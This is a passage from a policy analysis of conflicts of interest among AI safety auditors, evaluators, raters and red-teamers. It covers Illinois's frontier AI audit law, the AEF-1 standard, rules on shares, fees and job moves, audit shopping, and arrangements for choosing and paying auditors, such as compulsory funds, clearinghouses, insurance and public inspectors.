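Under the same manual, members of an official inquiry into torture should not be close to an organisation that may be responsible, or too close to a group to which the victim belongs. But the manual rejects blanket exclusions, such as barring every member of a large organisation because the victim is also a member. The same objection applies to a blanket ban on evaluators with past ties to AI developers.

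### Languages with few interpreters

Strict rules on interpreters' ties are hard to follow when few people speak a language. Investigators can look for an interpreter abroad who works by telephone or video. This may avoid local ties, but the interpreter can miss gestures and may not know the local dialect.

Investigators can also use two interpreters in a chain, where the first translates from the rare language into a more common one and the second translates from that into the investigator's language. If each correctly translates 95% of sentences and their mistakes are independent, only about 90% will come through correctly. The second interpreter usually cannot notice the first one's mistakes.

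Some investigators stop using interpreters and use a language that both sides partly know. refugees.dk describes a woman who could not hold a real conversation in English, although Danish police had spoken to her in English at several meetings and noted in her file that she understood it. Choosing a less qualified but independent AI evaluator carries a similar risk. A general security tester with no ties to the developer might not recognise that a model's answer about a virus was dangerous.

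Another approach would follow the ICC judges' distinction between supplying information and handling witnesses. An interpreter with ties to one side could explain an unfamiliar expression or suggest whom to interview, while someone else conducted the interview. Similarly, a biologist who had consulted for a developer could propose ways to attack a model's safeguards without deciding whether the model had passed. This would use scarce expertise while leaving the verdict to people without such ties, although they would need to know enough to question the biologist's advice.

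Recordings are especially valuable in rare languages, because an investigator can keep them until an unconnected interpreter is available. Red-teamers' transcripts can also be kept until an unconnected auditor is available, which would help because there are few AI auditors. But a review done after the developer has put the model on sale can't influence the decision to release it.

### Ratings without an original

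If a witness was recorded, a second interpreter can check the first one's work against the original words. Two good interpreters may phrase a sentence differently, but neither should turn "the manager has my passport" into "I can leave after a month". Many ratings can't be checked this way, because there may be no correct choice between the two answers a rater compared, even if the evaluator keeps both. Even the screened experts in Jha's data often disagreed, so one expert's disagreement is weak evidence that another was biased. Having different groups of raters repeat the work can still reveal that one group consistently favours a developer more than another group does.

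Some ratings are easier to check, because someone else can show that a date is wrong or that a program does not run. Another person can also retry a red-teamer's successful attack.

A red-teamer's omissions are much harder to check than an interpreter's. If an interpreter skips a sentence, the sentence is still on the recording, but a red-teamer who avoids an embarrassing subject leaves nothing to review. Another red-teamer would have to explore the model from scratch, preferably without seeing the first one's notes.

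Another difference is that interpreters should keep their opinions out of the translation, whereas developers often hire raters for their opinions. An interpreter who distrusts the police can still translate an officer's words accurately, but a rater who dislikes cautious answers will honestly give them low scores. Selection therefore matters more for raters than for interpreters.

Investigators may rely on a single interpreter, and Physicians for Human Rights points out that the interpreter's quality affects every part of the interview and the resulting report. AI evaluations can be less vulnerable to one person's bias when they use many raters, since one biased rater among 500 usually makes little difference. But the preferences of an expert who writes a rubric can affect every score, so the people who write rubrics and rating instructions need stricter checks for conflicts of interest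 than most individual raters do.

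## Which ties do laws and professional standards forbid or require auditors to disclose?

Rules for AI auditors are strictest about money. Illinois's new audit law and AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard, both restrict financial stakes in the developer, and the law also forbids pay that depends on the audit's result. Former jobs, friendships and other business with the developer get less attention, and the rules hardly cover the raters and red-teamers whose work an audit may rely on.

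### Compulsory audits in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of companies that develop the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York already had frontier AI laws, but these only require large developers to describe how they use third parties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

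Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make a weapon that kills more than 50 people. Developers write their own frameworks for managing these risks, including the thresholds for deciding when a model could be dangerous, so an auditor could truthfully report that a developer had complied with a weak framework.

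The Act defines independence mainly in financial terms. A developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it can't make the auditor's pay depend on the results. The auditor must also be competent, which includes having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

Auditors get a legal right to see everything they reasonably need. This should make them less dependent on the developer's goodwill than the embedded evaluators of 2026, who had to negotiate their access. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

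Only the state's Attorney General can sue over violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so a company just above the revenue threshold could be fined at most 0.2% of its annual revenue for skipping its first audit. These penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor who hides a conflict of interest faces no fine under the Act.

### Licences, registers and voluntary schemes

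Several other US laws and bills regulate who can act as an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. The table compares the main ones with Illinois's law. It is based on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of legislation up to October 2026.

| Law or bill | Must developers have an audit? | What the auditor needs | Who is in charge |
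|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Competence and no financial interest in the developer | Attorney General |
| California SB 813 | No | Proof of "expertise, independence, and documented methods" | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | No | Registration by 2029 | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No, it is a voluntary pilot | State approval, limited to five organisations | Department of Consumer Protection |
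| Federal FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Yes, every six months | A federal licence | Department of Commerce |

California's SB 813 makes independence a condition of becoming an IVO, but no developer has to use one. Connecticut gives companies a reason to volunteer, because those that pass can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. A favourable report could help a company defend itself in court, which would make a lenient verifier more valuable to it. It therefore matters how carefully Connecticut selects the five organisations.

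A licence can establish that an organisation is generally independent of the AI industry, but the organisation's ties to a particular developer can change from one job to the next. An IVO might get its licence in January and sign a consulting contract in March with a company it will assess in June. A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke a licence if the holder's independence were compromised, but somebody would have to tell the state about the contract.

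Another federal proposal, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. IVOs might then publish unfavourable findings more readily, without fearing a lawsuit from a rich developer. The protection would also make it hard for people harmed by a system to sue an IVO that had carelessly approved it.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER AI Act, its audits might replace those in Illinois. The Illinois law allows state officials to accept compliance with a federal law instead if the federal audit requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. State officials would have to decide whether the federal rules on independence were strict enough.

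Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Developers' own policies leave them more freedom. OpenAI promises third-party evaluation "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind "as appropriate". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate".

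The White House accord of September 2026 also does not specify a method, so a company could honour it by inviting a stranger or a close business partner. Kalkar and colleagues worry that such self-regulation could weaken independent verification. They suggest that licensing schemes draw on ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, the procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. A certificate for those procedures would not establish that a particular model was safe.

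### AEF-1 and the rules for each tie

AEF-1 applies to individual evaluations. According to Adan and colleagues, it covers whether evaluators had enough access, time and computing power, whether they controlled the scope, methods and presentation of their work, and whether they explained their methods. Evaluators should at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally also examine its inner workings. But the standard assumes that an evaluator already has access, so it is of little help to a team that cannot get access from any developer.

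Evaluators wrote much of the standard. SecureBio helped to develop it, and METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) records that METR staff contributed. Evaluators know from experience how a developer can spoil an evaluation, but they also have an interest in rules that their own organisations can meet. The same is true of Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Their proposals on conflicts of interest differ from AEF-1's.

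The next table compares the Illinois law with these and other rules.

| Tie | Illinois law | Other rules and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Developer and auditor may have no financial interest in each other | AEF-1: people with direct holdings, or whose close family have them, withdraw. Brundage and colleagues: lead auditors hold none, others disclose |
| Pay that depends on the result | Forbidden | Kalkar and colleagues: no extra pay for a favourable report or for finding more faults |
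| Consulting for the same client | No specific rule | Sarbanes-Oxley Act: financial auditors may not sell clients certain other services. Kalkar and colleagues: IVOs sell no advice or repairs to companies they assess |
| Length of service | No limit | Kalkar and colleagues: rotation is one way to share out work among qualified IVOs |
| Job moves | No waiting period | Brundage and colleagues: cooling-off periods in both directions |
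| Disclosure | Audit report names the staff and their conflicts | Brundage and colleagues: compulsory disclosure of financial relationships |

### Shares

AEF-1 would remove more people from an evaluation than Brundage and colleagues' proposal would. If two members of a six-person team own shares in the developer, AEF-1 requires both to withdraw, while the proposal lets both stay if they disclose the shares and neither leads the audit.

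Barring only lead auditors makes sense if the lead controls the conclusions. In Illinois, the lead auditor must sign the report and certify the results. But a specialist may have more influence over a particular finding. If one biologist designs and scores the only test of whether a model can help make a virus more dangerous, a lead with no shares may be unable to tell that the test was too easy. AEF-1's rule is safer in that case. The proposal's advantage is that teams can include a developer's former employees who cannot easily sell their shares. Under AEF-1, a team could still get some of that benefit by interviewing these people without letting them design tests or judge the results.

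AEF-1's rule on close family can exclude evaluators who own no shares themselves. AI companies often pay their staff partly in equity, so an evaluator married to a developer's engineer would usually have to withdraw. The rule applies only to direct holdings, so it would not exclude someone whose pension fund owned a tiny part of the developer. That seems reasonable, but the rule might also miss a large personal stake in another company that owned much of the developer.

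The Illinois law's ban on financial interests applies to the audit firm the developer hires, while the firm's report must list any conflicts of interest of the people who did the audit. On the most natural reading, a firm with no stake in a developer could send an auditor who personally owned shares in the developer, as long as the firm disclosed this in its report. However, the law does not define "financial interest", so the state's Attorney General or a court might read the ban more broadly.

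From 2027, large developers must also tell the state who owns them. A privately held company has to list everyone with a stake of at least 5%. This could reveal that an audit firm's parent company was a major investor, but it would not reveal that an individual auditor held $1 million of shares in a company worth $100 billion, which is a stake of 0.001%.

### Fees and other business

Fees that depend on the result are widely opposed. In its account of how it applies AEF-1, SecureBio rules out any funding that depends on its findings, and Apollo Research has a similar policy. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid higher pay for finding more failures, which could tempt an evaluator to count trivial faults.

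These bans do not restrict whom a developer hires for the next audit. An Illinois developer must hire an auditor every year, but it can pay a strict one in full and choose a more lenient firm the next year.

Consulting fees can give an auditor more reason to be lenient than the audit fee does. If a firm earns $2 million for auditing a developer and $20 million for advising it, a harsh report could cost the firm 11 times as much as it would if the firm did only the audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed in 2002, bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients, partly because these could be more lucrative than the audit. Kalkar and colleagues say that, for the same reason, IVOs should not sell advice or help with fixing problems to the companies they assess.

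Their wording might not cover Accenture's main tie to Anthropic. Accenture profits from helping other companies adopt Claude, so much of the money comes from those companies rather than Anthropic. To reach that tie, a rule would have to cover joint ventures and resale as well as advice to the developer. The evaluators' proposed ban on any other significant commercial business with the developer would cover all three.

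An auditor can also become an adviser without selling any extra services. In Illinois, an auditor who finds that a developer has not followed the rules must also give any recommendations for improvement. If the developer follows them and hires the same firm again, the auditor will be judging its own advice. To reduce this problem, Kalkar and colleagues suggest that evaluators describe the fault and the evidence that would show it had been fixed, and leave the developer to design the solution.

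Free use of models is harder to classify. In their study of African AI evaluation, Adan and colleagues distinguished resources that a provider can withdraw at will, such as credits for using its models, from grants that evaluators control until the funding period ends. In the 12 projects they examined, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access that those tests relied on were at most partly independent. A rule about shares would not cover this dependence. It is unclear whether Illinois would count free credits as a financial interest. If it did, METR might have to give up its free tokens before auditing a developer there.

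### Length of service and job moves

The Illinois law sets no limit on how long a developer can keep the same auditor. Rotation would reduce the risk of an auditor growing too close to the client, but each new team would have to learn the developer's internal systems. If that takes three months, it uses a quarter of a one-year appointment, compared with a twelfth of a three-year one.

Rotation would be especially disruptive for embedded evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, and one expected benefit is that evaluators who already know the systems can respond faster after an incident. A compromise would be to replace the lead evaluator every few years but keep the organisation and some of its staff. The new lead would have no earlier verdict to defend, although the organisation would still want to keep the client.

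Rotation between firms also works only if there are enough firms. If only two organisations can test a model for a particular danger, each knows it will soon be asking the developer for work again. The developer can compare them, so each has a reason to be more agreeable than the other.

Cooling-off periods can protect either an audit's readers or the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* presents them as a way to protect trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues want them in order to keep auditors independent, and would apply them both to people moving from AI companies into auditing and to people moving from auditing into AI companies.

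These aims can require different rules. If an evaluator has spent six months inside OpenAI, a contract designed to protect OpenAI's secrets might forbid a move to Anthropic but allow OpenAI to hire the evaluator. For a reader worried about favouritism, the job at OpenAI is the greater concern, because the evaluator may have been hoping for it while writing the report. To judge independence, readers therefore need to know which moves a cooling-off period forbids and for how long, not just that the contract contains one.

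Some of a former employee's expertise would go out of date during a long waiting period, because the field changes so quickly. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading developers, so a former employee who waited two years to assess an old employer would have missed about 12 releases. A narrower rule could bar former employees permanently from assessing systems they had built, and for a shorter time from assessing the rest of the company.

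Making people who leave an evaluator wait a year before working for any developer may deter some researchers from becoming evaluators, because developers are among the main employers of people with their skills. Limiting the ban to companies they have recently assessed would let them work for other developers. But this would help little at an organisation like METR, which assesses several of the leading developers, unless the rule applied to each person's own assignments.

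### What auditors have to disclose

Audit reports in Illinois must name the people involved, list their conflicts of interest and explain how the firm manages them. The developer has 30 days to publish the report on its website. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it generally has to describe and justify the redactions. None of those reasons would normally justify hiding that an auditor owned shares.

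The Illinois General Assembly did not define "conflict of interest". One firm might list former jobs, close friendships and free credits, while another might list only shareholdings. The second firm would appear more independent, even if it had more ties. A standard form with questions about each kind of tie would prevent this and make it easier to prove that an answer was false.

SecureBio's own policy is to disclose whether a developer funded an assessment, along with other potential conflicts. Developers can identify confidential business information for redaction but cannot use redaction to hide unfavourable findings, and SecureBio states whether any redaction affects the conclusions. These are one organisation's commitments, and under a voluntary standard the main penalty for breaking them would be a loss of trust.

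Nobody has a good way to disclose a shared outlook. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators will have opinions about AI, but want each finding linked to the evidence and decisions that led to it. A reader who distrusts METR's view of AI risk could then look for where that view affected the result. This is more useful than a declaration of beliefs, but it depends on the developer letting evaluators publish enough of the evidence.

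### Would strict rules leave too few experts?

The main objection to strict rules is that they would exclude too many of the few people able to do the work. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. Illinois's law could make the shortage worse because its auditors need access to experts in frontier model safety, many of whom learned their skills at the companies they would be auditing. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated that the 2028 start date gave the field about a year and a half to prepare.

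A rule about share ownership excludes fewer people if it covers only the company being assessed than if it covers every AI developer. Suppose there are five developers and 100 qualified people, 40 of whom own shares in one developer each, split evenly among the five. A rule against assessing a company whose shares you own leaves 92 people available for each developer, while a rule against owning shares in any AI developer leaves 60. AEF-1's recusal rule is of the first kind, so it should exclude fewer people than its critics might fear.

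The numbers are worse if most of the experts came from one company. If 30 of the 40 shareholders own shares in the same developer, 70 people remain to assess it. A narrow specialty, such as testing whether AI can help make biological weapons, might have only six experts, and losing four could make a good assessment impossible.

Much of an audit doesn't require rare knowledge. An Illinois auditor must check whether the developer reviewed its framework during the year, published changes within 30 days and put senior staff in charge of following it. An experienced auditor from banking or computer security could do this without having trained a model. Scarce experts could then concentrate on questions such as whether a safety test was difficult enough.

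Brundage and colleagues and Kalkar and colleagues would both let several firms work together or hire specialist subcontractors. Kalkar and colleagues would keep one lead organisation responsible for the whole assessment. The recusal rules would have to apply to subcontractors too, or a firm could remove a shareholder from its staff and hire the same person back as a consultant.

Over time, the pool can grow. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several levels and separate endorsements for specialties. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators' skills, sometimes with simulated cases hidden among their real work. Such tests would let people prove their ability without having worked at a famous AI company. Compulsory audits would also help, since firms have more reason to train staff when they expect steady demand.

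These replies are convincing for most of the work, but less so for the rarest specialties over the next year or two. In those fields, a rule could allow an expert with a conflict of interest to take part if there were no suitable alternative, as long as the report explained the exception and an unconnected person reviewed the expert's work. Unless firms had to look for alternatives first, they might come to treat the exception as routine.

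### Do the rules cover raters and red-teamers?

An auditor can meet all of these rules while relying on evidence from people who don't meet them. Suppose a developer hires its own red-teamers, who find no serious dangers, and an independent auditor then confirms that the developer tested the model as its framework required. The auditor's report will list the auditor's conflicts of interest but not those of the red-teamers, who had more influence on the result.

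The Illinois law does not mention raters or red-teamers. Its disclosure rule covers "personnel involved in the audit", which might include raters hired by the auditor but probably not those who worked for the developer months earlier. The law also requires developers to summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they need not say who chose or paid those evaluators. The other laws in Kalkar and colleagues' survey are also aimed at developers, auditors and IVOs.

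An auditor could still investigate, because the Illinois law grants access to all reasonably necessary materials, which arguably include red-teamers' contracts and the instructions given to raters. The auditor's report must describe the information reviewed, so the auditor could use it to warn readers that a conclusion rested on tests by people the developer had selected. But the law leaves both steps to the auditor's judgment, and an auditor who wanted to keep the client could decide not to ask for the contracts or instructions.

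Technical standards may not help much with human raters either. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automatically graded evaluations. But the people who write the questions and scoring rules for these evaluations can also have conflicts of interest.

Raters and red-teamers also get less protection when they report problems. In Illinois, if employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks want to report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, the developer cannot punish them for it or use a contract to stop them. A red-teamer on the developer's staff may qualify. A contractor hired through an annotation vendor probably does not, so a confidentiality agreement could stop them from reporting. Any member of the public can report a serious incident to the state, but slanted rating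 instructions may not count as one.

The Illinois General Assembly protected covered employees when they report to state and federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not when they report to the outside auditor. An employee who told the auditor that managers had removed the worst test results would need protection from another law.

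## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

A developer that chooses its own auditor can get a lenient audit by picking one it expects to be lenient. It can do this even if the fee does not depend on the verdict, or if a foundation or shared fund pays the fee. The main proposals therefore differ on who should choose the auditor as well as on who should pay.

### Shopping for a favourable audit

Suppose a system is unsafe and each auditor would wrongly pass it with a probability of 0.2. If an outside body assigns one auditor, the system passes 20% of the time. If the developer can hire several auditors and publish only the best result, it needs just one of them to make a mistake. When the auditors' mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one wrong pass among *n* auditors is:

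1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ

With four auditors, this is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and with ten it is 89%. All the auditors in this example are honest, and each could earn the same fee whatever they found.

The developer gains this advantage only if it can hide the failures. If it had to publish all four reports, all four would be passes only 0.16% of the time. But a developer that knows how lenient each auditor is may need only one audit. If four auditors wrongly passed 5%, 10%, 20% and 45% of unsafe systems, random assignment would let through 20% on average, but a developer that picked the most lenient auditor would get 45% through, with no unfavourable reports to hide.

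Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get the top rating for a package of securities from one credit rating agency would go to another, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

Auditors can also fail a safe system by mistake, so a developer may have a good reason to want a second opinion. A neutral body could appoint three auditors and follow the majority. If each auditor is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 10% of the time, at three times the cost of a single audit.

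A regulator can choose the auditor and still have the audited firm pay. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), for example, can require a financial firm to undergo a review by an independent expert, called a skilled person. Either the FCA or the firm appoints the expert, but the firm pays in both cases.

The table compares seven arrangements for AI.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main tie that remains or appears |
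|---|---|---|---|
| Developer choice with disclosure | Developer | Developer | Auditor hopes to be hired again |
| Donations | Developer and evaluator agree | Donors | Donors' views, and the need for access |
| Industry fund | Fund | Developers, voluntarily | Interests that developers share |
| Compulsory fund | Fund's administrator | Developers, by law | Administrator's politics and preferences |
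| Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Partisan pressure, and the need to attract developers |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through premiums | Insurer cares mainly about losses it covers |
| Public inspectors | Government | Mostly taxpayers | Government's politics |

### Developers' case for choosing their own evaluators

Developers choose most of their evaluators. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has a section on selecting external reviewers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes its members' aim as "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose third-party assessments".

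Security is the strongest reason to let developers choose their auditors. An evaluator may need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, or information that competitors would like to steal. The developer would suffer much of the harm from a leak, so it has reason to check an evaluator's security carefully.

Developers also know where they need help. The Frontier Model Forum sees outside assessments as a complement to its members' own, for example by confirming that internal tests measure the relevant risks. A company unsure about its biology tests might want a virologist who has examined similar models, but an administrator unfamiliar with the tests might send a general AI specialist.

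An inexperienced evaluator can also get a misleading result. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* summarises OpenAI's argument that a model's performance depends on the tools, memory and computing budget it has. An evaluator who sets these up badly could conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. That mistake would favour the developer, so the public has as much reason as the company to want an evaluator who knows the technology.

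A developer can quickly rehire an evaluator whose security and methods it has already checked. An outside body might need weeks to compare candidates, and the developer would then have to delay the release or go ahead without the audit.

These are good reasons to let developers object to an unqualified or insecure evaluator, but they do not require letting developers pick the replacement. Anthropic (2026) warned of "evaluator shopping" in a policy framework published in June. It suggested that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. The proposal was for future rules covering the whole industry, and in September Anthropic itself chose Accenture.

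Disclosure is the easiest measure to add when developers choose their own evaluators. It lets readers see that the company chose and paid the evaluator, but the evaluator still wants to be hired again. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new auditor laws, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess can create a conflict of interest. Respondents to a US government consultation had raised the same worry more than two years earlier, according to NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024).

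### Donations and trusts

Donations can free an evaluator from needing the developer's fee, but the evaluator still needs the developer's consent to access unreleased models. This is true even of METR, which refuses developers' money.

Donors can also have ties to AI companies. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits, raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI company employees. Its founder, Miles Brundage, told The Decoder that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. They may well want tougher audits, but they may also own shares in their employers. METR avoids this problem by refusing donations from employees of the leading developers.

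Donors' opinions can also make an evaluator look partisan. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism. A foundation can also affect the field through its choice of topics, without asking for a particular verdict. If it pays only for research on losing control of AI, fewer evaluators will study discrimination or privacy.

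Donations let experts start work without waiting for a new law, but the money can stop if donors lose interest. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need "a viable business model".

A company can make a donation hard to take back by putting it in a trust. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against Meta's content decisions. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years, or about $22 million a year. The trust's legal entity, rather than Meta, holds the members' contracts, and ending one early requires the trustees' agreement.

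An AI developer could fund evaluators in the same way, and then could not cut off their pay in the middle of an embarrassing investigation. But Meta still decides whether to add money to the trust, and a developer using this arrangement would have the same choice. An evaluator with five months of funding left would therefore have more reason to avoid criticising the developer than one with five years left.

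### A fund run by the industry

In a 2025 Tech Policy Press article, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie, of the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, proposed that leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the initial money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, set qualifications for assessors, and select and pay them.

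Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For the top companies, which then had capital budgets of $19 billion to $100 billion, this would come to roughly $10 million to $50 million. A company that spent more to build larger models would automatically pay more. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

Because the fund would choose the assessors, no single company could hire a lenient one. But all the companies might prefer assessors who rarely delay a release, and a company that disliked the fund's choices could stop contributing. If five companies paid equally, losing one would cut the budget by a fifth, so the fund's managers would have a reason to keep every company satisfied.

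The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has two safeguards against this kind of pressure. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the worldwide motor vehicle industry fund it jointly, so it does not depend entirely on companies with an interest in the findings. Its Research and Review Committees also work independently of the sponsors and of each other. An AI fund could likewise have one committee commission audits and another review the results.

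The institute produces research and does not decide whether a car can go on sale. An AI assessor whose findings could stop a launch would probably face more pressure from sponsors.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) proposes a narrower role for industry money. Companies could pay for shared testing tools, for example through the engineering body MLCommons, but not for deciding what counts as safe. Shared tools would make different evaluators' results easier to compare. Companies could still influence results by funding tools that measure some dangers better than others, so people without industry funding would need to decide which tools to build.

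### A compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make developers pay while preventing them from choosing the auditor. Under their proposal, two bodies would share the work. One would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed fund administrator would collect the money and assign the audits. An audit would proceed in five steps:

1. The developer pays a fee in advance, based on the likely amount of work.
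2. Qualified evaluators submit plans for the audit.
3. An independent committee rejects inadequate plans, then compares the cost of the others. If several evaluators qualify, it can rotate the work among them.
4. The developer can object to the chosen evaluator, but only because of a documented conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications.
5. The administrator pays the evaluator at agreed milestones, without needing to see the findings.

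The limit on objections is important because a developer that could remove auditors without giving a reason would remove the strictest ones. In the earlier example, random assignment among the four auditors gave an average wrong-pass rate of 20%. Removing the strictest auditor would raise the average to 25%, and removing the two strictest would raise it to 32.5%.

The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating audits and investigating incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto that work. Some money would go to training and to new evaluators, which could gradually make the choice of auditor less dependent on a few organisations.

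One model is the fee that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US regulator of financial auditors, which is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Public companies and broker-dealers have to pay the fee by law, and the board can take legal action if they don't, so a company can't cut the regulator's income after an unwelcome inspection. But the fee doesn't pay for audits, and public companies still hire their own audit firms. Kalkar and colleagues would go further by having a fund hire and pay the auditor.

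Under their scheme, the developer would neither pay nor choose the evaluator. The evaluator would still want more work, but would depend on the administrator for it. Stein and colleagues expect auditors chosen by a company to compete by being lenient, and those chosen by a public body to compete on quality. Competition on quality depends on the public body recognising good work. If the administrator valued cheap, quick audits, auditors would compete on price and speed instead, which is why Kalkar and colleagues want reviews of past audits to affect later assignments. Politicians could also influence the administrator through appointments to its committee.

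Assigning an auditor would take time. If comparing plans took six weeks, it would use up most of the roughly two months between releases at leading developers. An administrator could speed this up by checking evaluators' security and skills in advance and keeping a list of those ready to start. The administrator would still struggle if only one or two organisations could test for a particular danger.

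The trial in Gujarat offers some support for this approach, but an AI fund that left out the trial's back-checks might achieve much less.

### A clearinghouse that developers can join

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a similar plan with a voluntary fee in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors, collect the fee from companies that opted in and assign an auditor to each audit. Private firms would do the audits under government oversight.

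A voluntary scheme could probably begin sooner than a compulsory one, and developers might join if customers trusted its reports. But the developers with the most to hide could stay out. The clearinghouse would also depend on its members' fees, so it might hesitate to assign them very strict auditors in case they left. A compulsory fund would not run this risk, because developers could not leave it.

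Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent US Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, leaving them more exposed to partisan pressure. Private auditors might be less exposed than civil servants, but a federal clearinghouse would still choose the auditors, and an administration that wanted a particular result could pressure the people assigning the work.

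### Insurers with their own money at risk

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making developers buy liability insurance, because an insurer who underestimates the danger of a system may have to pay for the damage, while an auditor who passes a dangerous system may lose only some reputation. The insurer would assess the developer before setting a price and could inspect it again during the policy.

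Insurers sometimes act like private regulators, LawAI explains, because reducing risk lets them offer cheaper policies and win more customers, and because they profit from preventing claims once they have sold a policy. Car insurers, for example, pay for safety training and track how people drive. In the US nuclear industry, engineers from the insurer ANI inspected plants and recommended safety improvements, according to Reddy. Germany's TÜV inspection organisations grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865.

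The developer would normally still choose the insurer. If insurers made different errors in estimating the same risk, the one that underestimated it most would tend to offer the lowest price and get the business. This is also a form of shopping for a lenient assessor, but the insurer would bear the financial loss from its mistake.

The insurer also doesn't pay for damage above the policy limit. If the law required $1 billion of cover, an accident that caused $50 billion of damage would cost the insurer no more than one that caused $1 billion, so it would have little reason to pay for precautions that only made the worst accidents less severe. It would also have little reason to look for harms that rarely lead to successful claims, such as a slight political bias in millions of answers.

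Insurers also don't always inspect what they insure. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers often cannot see which AI models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify customers' precautions, so they mostly priced the risk instead of reducing it.

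Customers may withhold information because they fear that the insurer will use it to refuse a claim. An insurer may also prefer not to inspect a customer's systems. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, an insurer that finds a weakness in a customer's network and does nothing can face a claim itself. A law could require insurers to inspect and customers to give them access, but insurers would then need technical experts, who are as hard for them to find as for everyone else.

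AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds to cover larger losses from AI. Investors would put money into a separate company and receive regular payments from the developer, but could lose their money if a defined disaster occurred. Regulators could make these bonds a condition of a licence. The bonds' price would give some indication of how dangerous investors thought the developer was, although investors would need reliable evidence to set it.

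Under Trout's AI Disaster Insurance Program (2024), the government would replace private insurers and charge developers according to their risk. The government could cover losses that would bankrupt an insurance company. But Trout notes that the financial incentive disappears for existential risks, because no government could pay for them afterwards. Putting an assessor's money at stake therefore gives the public little protection against those risks.

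### Public inspectors

Government inspectors don't need fees from developers or donations. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) values outside evaluators' freedom to choose which risks to test. An auditor chosen by the company might examine only the dangers listed in its contract, while a public inspector with legal powers could also investigate unexpected ones.

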